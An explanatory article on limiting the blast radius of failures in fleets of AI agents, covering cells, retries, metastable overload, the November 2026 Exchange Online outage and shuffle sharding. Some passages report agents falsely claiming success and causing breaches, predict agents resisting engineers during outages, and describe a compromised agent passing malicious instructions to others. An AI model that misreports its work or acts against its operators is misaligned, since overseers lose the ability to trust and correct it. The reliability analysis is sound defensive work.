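# Containing failures in fleets of AI agents with cells, circuit breakers and load shedding

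## How one failure reaches many AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, which it uses to take actions such as editing files, calling other services and spending money. Organisations that run many copies of one agent have to ask how much else fails when one part fails, as operators of large websites have long done with their servers. Engineers call this the blast radius, meaning the share of users, machines or data that one failure can harm.

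Website operators have several methods for keeping the blast radius of a failure small, most of them named after things in older trades. A bulkhead, named after the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments, is any fixed partition of resources that stops one failing part from using up what the others need. A cell is a bulkhead around a whole service. It is a complete, separate copy that handles a fixed part of the work and shares as little as possible with the other copies. *What is a cell-based architecture?*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of ten cells serving 100 requests, where the failure of one cell leaves 90% of the requests unaffected. A circuit breaker stops calls or actions after too many failures and later tests whether to resume, much as an electrical breaker cuts the current when too much of it flows. A server sheds load when it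 refuses some work so that it can complete the rest, as power companies black out some districts to keep the grid up. A canary, named after the birds once used in coal mines, is the small part of a fleet that gets a change first, so that faults show up there before the change reaches the rest.

AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a training method that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output. Below, the term means the software switch, which sits outside the model and leaves it unchanged.

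### Agents, harnesses and fleets

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the loop that makes it an agent. The model receives a prompt and picks an action, software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. The software around the model, called the harness, holds the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tools, the permissions and the checks. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary parts: the loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what text the model sees, and controls such as limits and verification.

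Gertler and colleagues prefer a finer division into eight components, which separates the sandbox from the permissions. The sandbox sets what a process can reach, and the permissions set what the agent may do there without asking. This distinction matters for containment because an agent can delete everything inside its sandbox even when the sandbox is intact.

Harness defects deserve as much attention as model defects, because the harness strongly affects how an agent behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Mobile, on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the model completed one task in the first harness and six in the second, and the exact ratio means little.

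An instance is one running copy of an agent, and a fleet is all the instances that one operator runs. Instances of one model have identical weights, the numbers set during training. They usually also have the same system prompt and tools, and they reach the model through the same provider. Often they log in under the same name. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. These percentages are rough because the survey had 228 responses and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

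Instances differ in their tasks, their context (the messages, files and earlier steps given to the model) and the words selected by chance. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws from them at random, so even two instances with the same input can act differently.

The example used throughout is an online shop that runs 1,000 customer service agents on one model. The agents are split into 20 cells of 50, and each cell has its own database and serves its own twentieth of the customers. Every agent takes 6 consequential actions a minute, meaning actions that change something outside the agent, such as a refund or an email. That makes 300 a minute for each cell and 6,000 for the fleet. A failure that stays inside one cell has a blast radius of 5%.

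### Cascading failure and common-cause failure

In a cascading failure, each failed part makes the next one more likely to fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's guide to running reliable services, gives an example with two clusters of servers. Cluster A is healthy and handling 1,000 requests a second when cluster B fails. B's traffic moves to A, which now gets 1,200. A can't handle that many, so its servers begin to crash or miss deadlines, and it completes well under 1,000 requests a second.

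In a common-cause failure, several parts fail from the same cause, without one bringing down another. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three monitoring agents from one model family watch a network. When a connection briefly times out, all three separately mistake this for broken hardware and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup equipment. If the operator had installed three agents so that two could outvote a mistaken third, the vote would not have prevented the switch, because all three made the same mistake.

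Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, since a reactor's backup pumps are of little use if they all fail together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a 2007 manual for classifying such events, sets four criteria: two or more components must fail or degrade; they must do so close enough together in time to put the safety function in doubt; a single cause and a single "coupling mechanism" must account for the failures; and the failures must lie within the defined boundary of the component. A coupling mechanism is whatever exposes all the components to the same cause, such as a common design or maintenance routine. For agents, it is the shared model and harness. The first criterion also covers components with a hidden deficiency that would have made them fail if they had been needed, so a thousand agents with the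 same dormant defect would meet it before any of them had done anything wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how much a common cause matters. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, in *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, model a system of two components, each of which fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour. They set β, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, at 0.1. Over ten hours each component then has about a 1% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability

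0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The shared cause alone strikes with probability

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

So a shared cause behind only a tenth of the failures makes losing both components roughly ten times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. Adding more copies doesn't help much. In the simplest version of this model, the shared cause disables every copy, so extra copies make it very unlikely that all of them fail independently but don't change the chance that the shared cause disables them all.

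The two kinds of failure also need different defences. Xie and colleagues distinguish a cascade, which starts in one component and spreads to others, from a common-cause failure, in which the cause strikes all the components directly. A wall between cells can interrupt a cascade, because the failure has to cross it to spread, but it doesn't stop a common cause, which is already present on both sides.

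The wider literature uses these terms less consistently. *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, finds no universally accepted definition of failure dependence, and one of the classifications it reviews puts shared deterioration and load passed between components in the same category. Real outages also combine the two. Microsoft (2026) traces the Exchange Online outage of that November to one hidden defect in many servers, followed by an automatic redistribution of their traffic.

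### Five routes

A failure can reach many instances in five ways: overload, a shared dependency, a simultaneous release, a shared flaw that gets triggered, and contact between agents. Overload and contact are cascades, and the other three are common causes.

When an overloaded unit fails, its work moves to healthy units and can overload them too. Suppose each cell in the example fleet can handle 10% more than its normal load, and the shop sends a failed cell's customers to the remaining cells. After one cell fails, the other 19 each carry about 5% more than normal, which is within their limit. After a second failure, the remaining 18 each carry about 11% more, which is over the limit, and every further failure adds to the load on the rest.

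A shared dependency is anything that all the instances need, such as the model provider, the network or the login service. On 14 December 2025 a network routing mistake at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, caused traffic to its back-end systems to vanish for 78 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models as degraded, so an operator who switched from one to the other would have gained little. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page from an independent outage tracker, records a similar event, also of 78 minutes, with errors on at least five current Claude models. If every call had failed for that long, the example fleet would have missed 468,000 actions with all 20 of its cells in perfect order. (The true figure would be lower, since "elevated errors" means that some calls got through.)

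A dependency can also keep running but supply false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that in groups of agents that vote or debate, variety among the agents does not prevent a joint failure when they all read the same faulty evidence, such as results from a corrupted search index.

In a simultaneous release, the operator changes a prompt, tool, permission or model version for every agent at once, so any defect, such as a bad line in a shared system prompt, reaches them all together. AWS counts bad software updates among the failures that cells contain, but that holds only if the operator updates the cells one after another. The defender has an advantage here, because someone chooses when to make the change and can start with a few agents. However, Gertler and colleagues note that some agents now edit their own tools and configuration during a run, and such edits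 need not pass through any release process.

A shared flaw is a defect that every instance has because all use the same model, harness or code. It can have no effect for months until a trigger (an input, a date, a load or a change) sets it off. For example, a certain phrase in a customer's email might lead the shop's model to issue a refund twice, 30% of the time. If a marketing campaign then puts the phrase into thousands of customers' replies, and each of the 1,000 agents meets it once, about 300 agents will issue a double refund, give or take 30. Random sampling determines which agents these are but does almost nothing to limit how many. The chance that no agent in a given cell of 50 issues a double refund is 0.7 to the power of 50, or about one in 55 million.

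Cells help if the trigger stays in one cell. For example, a cell can contain what AWS calls a "poison pill" request, which sets off a specific failure in whatever handles it, as long as only one customer sends it. A trigger that appears in all 20 cells is harder to contain. It is still hard to say how often this happens to agents in practice. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warned that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but said that evidence from deployed systems was limited. By August, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) described joint failure among agents with one base model as "no longer a conjecture".

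Failures can also spread through contact between agents, the route least common among ordinary servers. Agents send one another messages in plain language and read from shared memory, and a message can contain instructions as well as facts. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others, and notes that shared memory makes the damage much harder to roll back. This can also happen without an attacker. If one of the shop's agents mistakenly writes "refunds no longer need approval" in a shared notebook, every agent that reads the notebook may act on it. Cells stop this only if neither messages nor shared data pass between them.

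### How agents differ from servers

Engineers developed the methods in this field for servers. A failing server usually times out or returns an error code, which monitoring software counts as an error. An agent can fail even when every call it makes reports success. If it refunds the wrong customer, for example, the model has responded and the payment service has accepted the request, so the monitoring software counts no errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats an agent's conduct as a level of failure separate from its technical components.

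An agent's report on its own work is a poor substitute for an error code. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that, averaged over 16 models, agents claimed success they had not achieved in 27.4% of runs in plain test settings, 39.8% when the researchers added faults to the environment, and 61.4% when they combined several hazards. Unintended damage to other things rose from 1.5% of runs in the plain settings to 20.0% in the combined ones. The researchers built these settings to be difficult, so the higher figures are a poor guide to an average working day but a better guide to a day when things go wrong, which is when an operator most needs accurate reports.

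People are also worse at predicting what a failing agent will do. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein drew this lesson from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents caused security breaches at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein predicts that some companies will let agents repair outages, that the agents will one day make a complicated outage worse, and that engineers will then have to fight agents that keep trying to fix it.

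Agents also act on systems that their operator does not control, and the International AI Safety Report notes that people get fewer chances to intervene before harm occurs. If a web server crashes while drawing a page, the user can reload it without harm. But an agent can't undo sending an email or deleting the only copy of a record, and trying again may repeat the damage. The shop may recover a mistaken refund if the customer cooperates. A fleet-wide stop, often called a kill switch, halts every instance at once but does not reverse what the agents have already done. If a fault affects the whole example fleet and ten minutes pass before anyone uses the stop, the agents will have taken up to 60,000 wrong actions, and staff must sort through them to find the ones they can still undo.

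## Overload that spreads from failed servers to healthy ones

An operator who sends a failed server's work to the healthy servers assumes that they have room for it. If a fraction f of the servers fails and the rest share all the work equally, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its former load. If 14% of the servers fail, each remaining server carries about 16% more, because 1/0.86 is about 1.16. The percentage increase in load is always larger than the percentage of servers lost, and the gap widens as more servers fail. Losing a quarter of the servers adds a third to the load on the rest, losing half doubles it, and losing 80% multiplies it by five.

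Whether the remaining servers can handle the extra load depends on how busy they were before the failure. If 14% of the servers fail, the rest go from 70% of capacity to 81% and keep working. If they started at 86%, they reach 100%, and one more failure overloads all of them at once. In general, servers running at a fraction u of their capacity can handle the loss of up to 1 − u of their number. The example fleet has 10% headroom, so it runs at about 91% of capacity and can survive the loss of one cell but not two.

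Overload also reduces the useful work a server does, and can reduce it to almost nothing even while the server is constantly busy. Requests queue up, and a client that has waited ten seconds may give up. Its request often stays in the queue anyway, so the server later spends time on an answer that nobody is waiting for.

### How retries multiply the load

Clients that get no answer usually try again. This works well when failures are rare and unrelated, but if the service is failing because it is overloaded, retries add to the load. The problem is worst when several layers of software all retry. Suppose an agent's harness calls the shop's order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database. If the harness and the two services each make up to four attempts, a single refund can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database.

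The figure of 64 is a maximum, and the average depends on how often attempts fail. If each attempt at the database fails independently with probability p, the three layers together behave like one client that makes up to 64 attempts and stops at the first success. The average number of attempts is 1 + p + p² + ... + p⁶³.

| Chance that an attempt fails | Average attempts, one layer that retries | Average attempts, three layers that retry |
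|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

On an ordinary bad day, when one attempt in ten fails, the extra layers add almost no load, so an operator has little reason to notice them. They add the most load when nearly every attempt fails, which is also when the database is least able to handle it. In a real overload, p, the chance that an attempt fails, also rises, because the extra attempts make further attempts more likely to fail.

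### Metastable failure

A service can stay down after the problem that triggered the outage is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) provides a framework for these cases, based on years of running large systems. A metastable failure starts when a trigger, such as a traffic spike or the loss of some machines, overloads the system. The overload then creates more load or reduces the work that gets done, and this sustaining loop keeps the system overloaded even after the trigger is removed. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary overload, in which throughput recovers once the shock is over.

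Suppose that one shared permission service has to approve every action in all 20 cells of the example fleet. The fleet takes 6,000 actions a minute, or 100 a second, and the service can approve up to 125 a second. If requests arrive faster than that, the service wastes so much time on requests whose senders have given up that it approves only 50 a second in time. Each harness makes up to four attempts per action, and new customers keep arriving at the usual rate.

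On a normal day, 100 requests arrive each second and all succeed. Then a network fault delays answers for half a minute, the harnesses retry, and requests climb past 125 a second. The service now approves only 50 of the 100 actions attempted each second, so half of all actions fail on all four attempts. If p is the chance that an attempt fails, then p⁴ = 0.5 and p is about 0.84. At that failure rate, each action makes 3.1 attempts on average, and the service receives about 314 requests a second. These retries keep the service overloaded hours after the network has recovered, even though customers are requesting no more actions than before the fault.

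A return to normal demand is not enough to end the overload. In this example, the overload lasts until new actions fall below about 57 a second, so the shop would have to pause roughly 430 of its 1,000 agents. Once the queue has cleared, the shop can restart them all, and the service will handle the same 100 actions a second without overloading again.

The failure lasts because retries add load while the overload cuts output. If the service kept approving 125 actions a second under any load, it would work through the extra requests and recover by itself. Refusing excess requests with little processing can therefore break the loop.

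*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) reviews public incident reports to see how common such failures are. It identifies them at organisations ranging from the largest cloud companies to small firms, and examines 22 in depth. The pattern is therefore widespread, but published incidents can't give a rate, because companies choose which outages to write up.

Metastable failures are harder to predict than to explain. Bronson and colleagues (2021) surveyed fixes that engineers had devised after particular incidents, and called a systematic defence against unknown metastable failures an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposed combining queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to work out when a given service is vulnerable. Such a model needs the servers' true limits, but the engineers who ran Microsoft's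 email service in November 2026 were working from incorrect ones.

### The Exchange Online outage of November 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, pass through a layer of servers that Microsoft calls the networking gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft changed the software on these servers to fix an earlier problem, and the change introduced a defect. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, describes it as a latent Windows defect that was specific to a configuration Exchange Online used and absent from standard Windows.

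The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets one process at a time use a piece of shared data while the others wait. On a server with more processor cores, more processes compete for the same lock, so the more powerful machines were more vulnerable. Microsoft had run its load tests on older, weaker hardware, according to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The company had released the change gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

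On 12 November, North America reached its busiest hours while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. About 15 hours earlier, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved its traffic from a separate gateway to the one that Exchange used. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report calls it planned maintenance. The outage therefore looks less like bad luck, since Microsoft had chosen to take those servers out.

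In its final report, Microsoft also judges that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. By the arithmetic above, a 14% loss put 16% more load on each remaining server, in addition to the Teams traffic. The defect had lowered the load at which a server seized up, but nobody had measured the new limit, so the capacity plan would still have shown enough room.

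A few servers had begun to fail in some regions after the Teams move. At the US peak many more failed, and Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to healthy servers, as intended. Those servers had the same defect and now had more load, so they failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, which left the rest with about five times their normal share of the traffic.

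Kentik, a network monitoring company owned by Infoblox, tracked this failure from outside Microsoft. It combines traffic records from many broadband providers with the domain names that users' devices look up, so it can tell Exchange traffic from that of other Microsoft services. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) reports that traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34 UTC. Eight minutes later it had collapsed across most of the US and Canada. By 17:52 the failure had reached India, Brazil and London, and it then spread to Singapore, Mexico and the US West Coast. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84%.

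Kentik also found that connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the expected level as mail programs and phones kept retrying, while responses from Microsoft fell to about 73% below it. If that peak came while four-fifths of the gateway servers were down, each server still running faced more than eight times its usual number of attempts. The 68% rise is far below the theoretical multiples of 4 or 64, probably partly because many mail programs wait between attempts. Kentik also counted only connections between users and Microsoft, so its figures exclude any retries among Microsoft's own servers.

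Recovery took much longer than the collapse. Microsoft's engineers received a high-priority alert at 16:20 UTC, but it took them until 19:20 to establish that the extra load came from missing servers and not from extra demand, since the two look the same on an overloaded server. By 22:00 they had restarted many servers without lasting effect, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it returned. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old, as Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains.

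At 07:20 the next morning the engineers began restoring the earlier version of the code, bringing servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe. Kentik saw traffic start to recover around 11:20. Connection attempts jumped again at that point as the waiting devices reconnected together. Webmail was back to normal worldwide by 14:17.

Accounts of the outage differ on how long it lasted because they measure different things. Kentik measured nearly 18 hours from the collapse in traffic to the first clear recovery. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) also reports nearly 18 hours for Redmond's own organisation, but counts from Microsoft's earlier start time. Microsoft's official figure is 23 hours and 50 minutes, ending at 16:10 UTC on 13 November. Engineers still had a backlog of email to clear then, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved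 only at 04:15 on 14 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

Infoblox calls the outage a metastable failure, and the evidence mostly supports that. Exchange stayed down even after two of the three conditions ended overnight, when the US peak passed and Teams moved off the failing gateway. But the outage isn't a pure example, because the defect was still on the servers and made each one easier to overload. Engineers had to remove the defect and control how fast traffic returned, and the public timeline doesn't show whether either step alone would have been enough.

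### Why the partitions did not hold

Microsoft divides its gateway into partitions to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others. In its preliminary report, it acknowledged that the partitions "did not stop the cascading failure" and attributed this to "a separate issue". The shared defect therefore does not explain the whole spread, because something was also wrong with the partitions.

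The order of events suggests that working isolation between partitions could have kept most of them running. When Exchange traffic in India collapsed, it was after 11 at night there and nearly 2 in the morning in Singapore. Local demand is very unlikely to have overloaded the servers at those hours, so redirected traffic from the Americas is the likelier cause. Every partition had the defect, but most were working until the automatic failover triggered it.

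When load triggers a flaw that both sides of a partition share, the partition can still protect the healthy side, as long as the operator's own traffic manager can't move load across it. Users on the failed side get no service until it recovers. The example shop loses 5% of its service for each failed cell whose customers are left to wait, or 10% for two cells. Moving those customers to healthy cells avoids any loss after one failure but may bring down the whole fleet after two. A partition doesn't protect against a trigger that reaches every cell on its own, such as a phrase in a marketing email.

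Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Office apps avoided most of the outage by moving to other paths when Microsoft's main gateway failed. Microsoft runs two independent gateways of different design. Kentik's data show these services keeping to their usual daily patterns, although Microsoft lists all of them except the Office apps as affected. Office Watch explains most of this discrepancy by reporting that the trouble was mainly in features that depend on Exchange, and that Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people. Exchange itself could not switch "for scale reasons". A backup of a different design therefore limited the damage, but the same ability to switch gateways had earlier put the Teams traffic on Exchange's servers.

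### Agents that retry, replan and call for help

During the recovery, Microsoft said the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a post reproduced in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). Most of the clients that overloaded the gateway were ordinary mail programs, which can do little except retry the same connection. Agents can respond to a failure in more ways, most of which add load. The numbers below are calculated for the example fleet, not measured on a real one.

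A single agent can retry a failed call at three layers: the code library that calls the model provider or the tool, the harness around it, and the model, which may call the tool again in response to the error message. If each layer makes up to four attempts, one call can become as many as 64 before it reaches the shop's own services. An engineer can look up the limits for the library and the harness in a configuration file, but no file records how often the model will try again.

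Even a modest rate of connection attempts can overload a network. On 13 November, the day after the Exchange collapse began, a US aviation network became saturated and flights across the country stopped. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the rate as 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the installation of a new router as the leading hypothesis for the cause. A thousand agents that each tried to connect once in that time would produce the same rate. Many networks could easily handle this, but an operator should know whether its own can.

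When agents replan around a failed tool, they move load to services that were healthy. Suppose a refund tool that normally handles 30 of the fleet's 100 actions a second fails. A simple program would keep calling it, but an agent may decide to offer store credit instead, using a tool that normally handles 2 actions a second. Because all 1,000 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, many are likely to pick the same alternative. If all of them do, the store credit tool gets 32 actions a second, 16 times its usual load. Each agent's decision is sensible, but together they can overload the second tool, just as Microsoft's failover overloaded the next server.

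If each agent waits for an answer before making its next call, 1,000 agents can never have more than 1,000 calls outstanding, however severe the failure. This limit protects everyone, but it no longer holds if agents can launch helpers, which are further agents that work on parts of a task. If each stuck agent launches three helpers, up to 4,000 calls can be outstanding, and more if the helpers launch their own.

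Restarting a failed task from the beginning may be the retry habit that adds the most load. Suppose a task needs 40 successful model calls and 10% of calls fail. If the harness repeats only the failed call, the task takes about 44 calls on average. If it restarts the whole task after every failure, it needs 40 successes in a row, which takes an average of (0.9⁻⁴⁰ − 1)/0.1, or about 667 calls. That is nearly 17 times the normal load. At a 2% error rate, the same harness needs about 62 calls. A harness that saves its progress after each step avoids nearly all of this extra load, and also avoids repeating actions, such as refunds, that went through before the failure.

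Unlike mail programs, agents can read an error message with instructions to retry in ten minutes, and do other work in the meantime. This only helps if someone writes the message and the harness lets the agent wait. The wait should also vary between agents so that all 1,000 don't retry in the same second.

Separate cells alone don't stop overload from spreading, because agents in all 20 cells send their requests and retries to the same model provider. The risk of overload also continues after the provider recovers. A complete outage of 78 minutes would leave the example fleet 468,000 actions behind. With 10% spare capacity, it could catch up by 600 actions a minute, so clearing the backlog would take 13 hours, assuming nothing else went wrong and the shop dropped no requests. If every agent started on the backlog at once, they could overload the provider or the shop's own services again.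 The shop can reduce that risk by restarting the cells one at a time, adding 5% of the fleet at each step and checking that the services stay up before it adds the next.

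## Cells, bulkheads and shuffle sharding

A partition protects the healthy side only if nothing harmful can cross it, and at Exchange Online, redirected traffic crossed the partitions. Much of the work of building a cell-based service is therefore deciding what may pass between cells. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) divides such a service into cells, which do the work; a router, which sends each request to the right cell; and a control plane, which creates and updates cells and moves customers between them.

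### How a cell-based service works

The router picks a cell using the partition key, a value that nearly every request carries, such as a customer number. The key should follow the natural divisions of the work, so that few requests need data from two cells. A customer number suits the example shop because a refund concerns one customer's order and payment. If the key were a product number, a refund for a lamp and a chair might need data from two cells.

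The router also needs a rule that assigns each key to a cell. A simple one scrambles the customer number, divides it by the number of cells and uses the remainder. This spreads customers evenly, but if the shop went from 20 cells to 21, about 95% of its customers would have to move because their remainders would change. Consistent hashing, a family of rules that limit such moves, would move only about 5%, which is an even share for the new cell. AWS recommends supplementing any such rule with a table of exceptions, so that staff can assign particular customers to particular cells. The shop could use the table to quarantine a customer whose messages keep breaking agents.

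Each cell has its own servers, database and queues, and AWS also encourages operators to give each one a separate cloud account. Calls between cells quickly weaken the protection. Suppose one of the shop's 20 cells is down and a refund takes ten calls to internal services. If all ten calls stay in the customer's own cell, 5% of refunds fail. If each call goes to a random cell, about 40% of refunds (1 − 0.95¹⁰) reach the failed cell. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* uses the same arithmetic to explain why some of its basic services keep traffic inside one zone, a group of data centres that shares no power supply with other zones.

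A cell also has a fixed maximum size, so when the service grows, the operator adds cells instead of enlarging the existing ones. Engineers can then test a cell realistically by loading it until it breaks, which is rarely practical with a whole service. On 13 June 2023, one cell of AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, grew past a size that no cell had reached before. This triggered a hidden software defect that stopped the cell from fully using the computing capacity it was adding. Lambda's other cells kept working. AWS then fixed the defect in every region and set out to limit all cells to a size it had tested.

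Size also affects recovery time. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that carries traffic to customers' websites, took about 4.5 hours to recover from a crash on 29 October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that its servers had to reprocess the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers before they could serve traffic, so recovery time grew with the number of customers. Microsoft has since changed the software to load active customers first, and planned to divide the service into small cells by June 2026, which would limit the number of customers whose settings each cell must reprocess after a crash.

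When a customer outgrows a cell or a cell fills up, the control plane has to move a customer to another cell. It copies the customer's data to the new cell, makes the new copy the official one, redirects requests and deletes the old data. The switch needs extra care in an agent fleet, because two agents may issue the same refund if a case is open in both cells. Begg and Kang (2025), in *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture*, advise operators to test such moves continuously with dummy accounts. They also warn that unbalanced cells cancel the benefit of using cells. If one cell serves 30% of the shop's customers, its failure interrupts service for all of them, however many other cells there are.

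### Choosing the size of a cell

When one of the example fleet's 20 cells fails, the shop loses 5% of its service. AWS asks operators whether they would prefer 5% of every customer's requests to fail, or every request to fail for 5% of customers. For agents, the second is usually better. Staff will notice a failed cell within minutes but may overlook one wrong refund in 20 across the whole shop. Afterwards, they also have only one cell's records to check instead of 20.

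Smaller cells reduce the loss further, but they need more spare capacity in total, because a busy cell can't use idle agents from a quiet one. Suppose an average of 1,000 customers need an agent at any moment, and they arrive independently. In a cell with an average of m customers, the number who need an agent at a given moment has a standard deviation of about √m. A cell with 2√m spare agents then has enough roughly 98% of the time.

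| Number of cells | Average agents in use per cell | Service lost if one cell fails | Spare agents per cell | Spare agents in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 63 | 63 |
| 5 | 200 | 20% | 28 | 141 |
| 20 | 50 | 5% | 14 | 283 |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 6 | 632 |

The fleet's 10% headroom would be ample for a single pool, but in a cell of 50 it covers only five extra customers, and some customers would have to wait about a fifth of the time. AWS's guide lists fewer idle resources as an advantage of small cells and better use of capacity as an advantage of large ones. These claims can hardly both be right, and the calculation above supports the one about large cells.

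Spare agents may be cheap, since an idle agent makes no model calls, but the cost of databases, monitoring and staff time for each extra cell is harder to avoid. For this shop, 20 cells look like a reasonable choice. Going to 100 would cut the loss from 5% to 1%, but it would more than double the number of spare agents and require five times as many databases.

The number of cells doesn't by itself change the average amount of downtime. Twenty cells have 20 times as many failures as one large system, each with a twentieth of the effect. AWS argues that cells are still better because engineers can test them fully and repair them faster. The Lambda outage supports the point about testing, but AWS gives no failure rates.

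### Shuffle sharding

When one customer's requests break a cell, every customer in that cell loses service. Shuffle sharding reduces the damage by giving each customer its own random combination of workers (servers or other units that handle requests). AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes how the company invented the method for Route 53, a service that looks up the network addresses for domain names and that attackers often flood with traffic.

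If an operator divides eight workers into four fixed pairs, a customer whose request crashes any worker that handles it will crash one pair, and a quarter of the customers will lose service. With shuffle sharding, each customer gets one of the 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. The request still crashes two workers, but only customers with exactly the same pair lose service, about one in 28. Another 12 of the 28 pairs include one crashed worker. Those customers can keep using their other worker, as long as their software retries there and the worker has room.

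The number of combinations grows very quickly. With 100 workers and five for each customer, there are

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520 combinations.

About 77% of the possible sets of five workers have no worker in common with any given customer's five, and only 2% have two or more. Route 53 gives each domain four of its 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, so AWS can ensure that no two customers' domains share more than two servers. Cortex, a monitoring system that many customers can share, has adopted shuffle sharding too. Its manual, *Shuffle Sharding*, recommends the method so that a customer who uses up the memory of some servers doesn't bring down everyone else.

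Shuffle shards overlap, so they aren't cells, and AWS advises using them only inside a cell. They are also better suited to work that needs no stored data. The shop could assign each customer to three of the 50 agents in a cell, which gives 19,600 combinations. If a customer sent a file that crashed the harness, the cell would lose three agents, but almost certainly no other customer would lose service. The harness would need to check what a failed agent had already done before another took over, or the second agent might repeat a refund.

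This protection depends on very few customers sending the harmful request. If it is in a marketing email that thousands of customers reply to, or on a web page that every agent reads, it can reach every combination of workers. The table compares 100 workers in 20 fixed cells of five with the same workers in shuffle shards of five, when randomly chosen customers send a request that crashes every worker assigned to them.

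| Customers who send the harmful request | Customers without service, fixed cells | Customers without service, shuffle shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 1 in 75 million |
| 14 | 51% | 3% |
| 45 | 90% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% |

These figures overstate how well shuffle sharding works, because they assume that the remaining workers can take on any amount of extra work. With 14 senders, about half the workers are down and the others have twice their normal load. If just 0.1% of a shop's 100,000 customers sent the request, the shop would lose nearly everything.

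If the request makes an agent do the wrong thing without crashing it, the assignment of customers to agents makes no difference, because every agent that receives the phrase is equally likely to issue a double refund.

### What undoes isolation

Every cell depends on the router, so a fault there can cut off all of them. AWS advises operators to keep the router as simple as possible. It should only find the right cell and forward the request. It can also keep its map of customers in memory, so it continues to work when the control plane fails.

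AWS calls this property static stability. A statically stable system keeps working as before when something it depends on fails, without making any changes. This often requires idle capacity. In an example from AWS, a service that needs six servers, spread over three zones, must run nine to survive the loss of a zone without starting new ones.

Control planes fail more often than the systems they manage, because they are more complicated. Dividing a fleet into cells therefore does little to contain failures if every cell needs the control plane every few minutes. Suppose the shop's control plane gives each agent an access token that lasts an hour, with renewals spread evenly. If the control plane fails, half the agents in every cell lose access within 30 minutes and the rest within an hour. Longer-lived tokens would keep them working, but would make it harder to cut off an agent that misbehaves.

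AWS has a similar dependency. Its permissions service, IAM, can check requests in each region separately, but according to AWS's documentation, it has a single control plane for all commercial regions, in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*, creating or deleting a storage bucket in any region also depends on Northern Virginia, because bucket names must be unique worldwide. A recovery plan that involves changing permissions or creating or deleting buckets may therefore fail during an outage in Northern Virginia.

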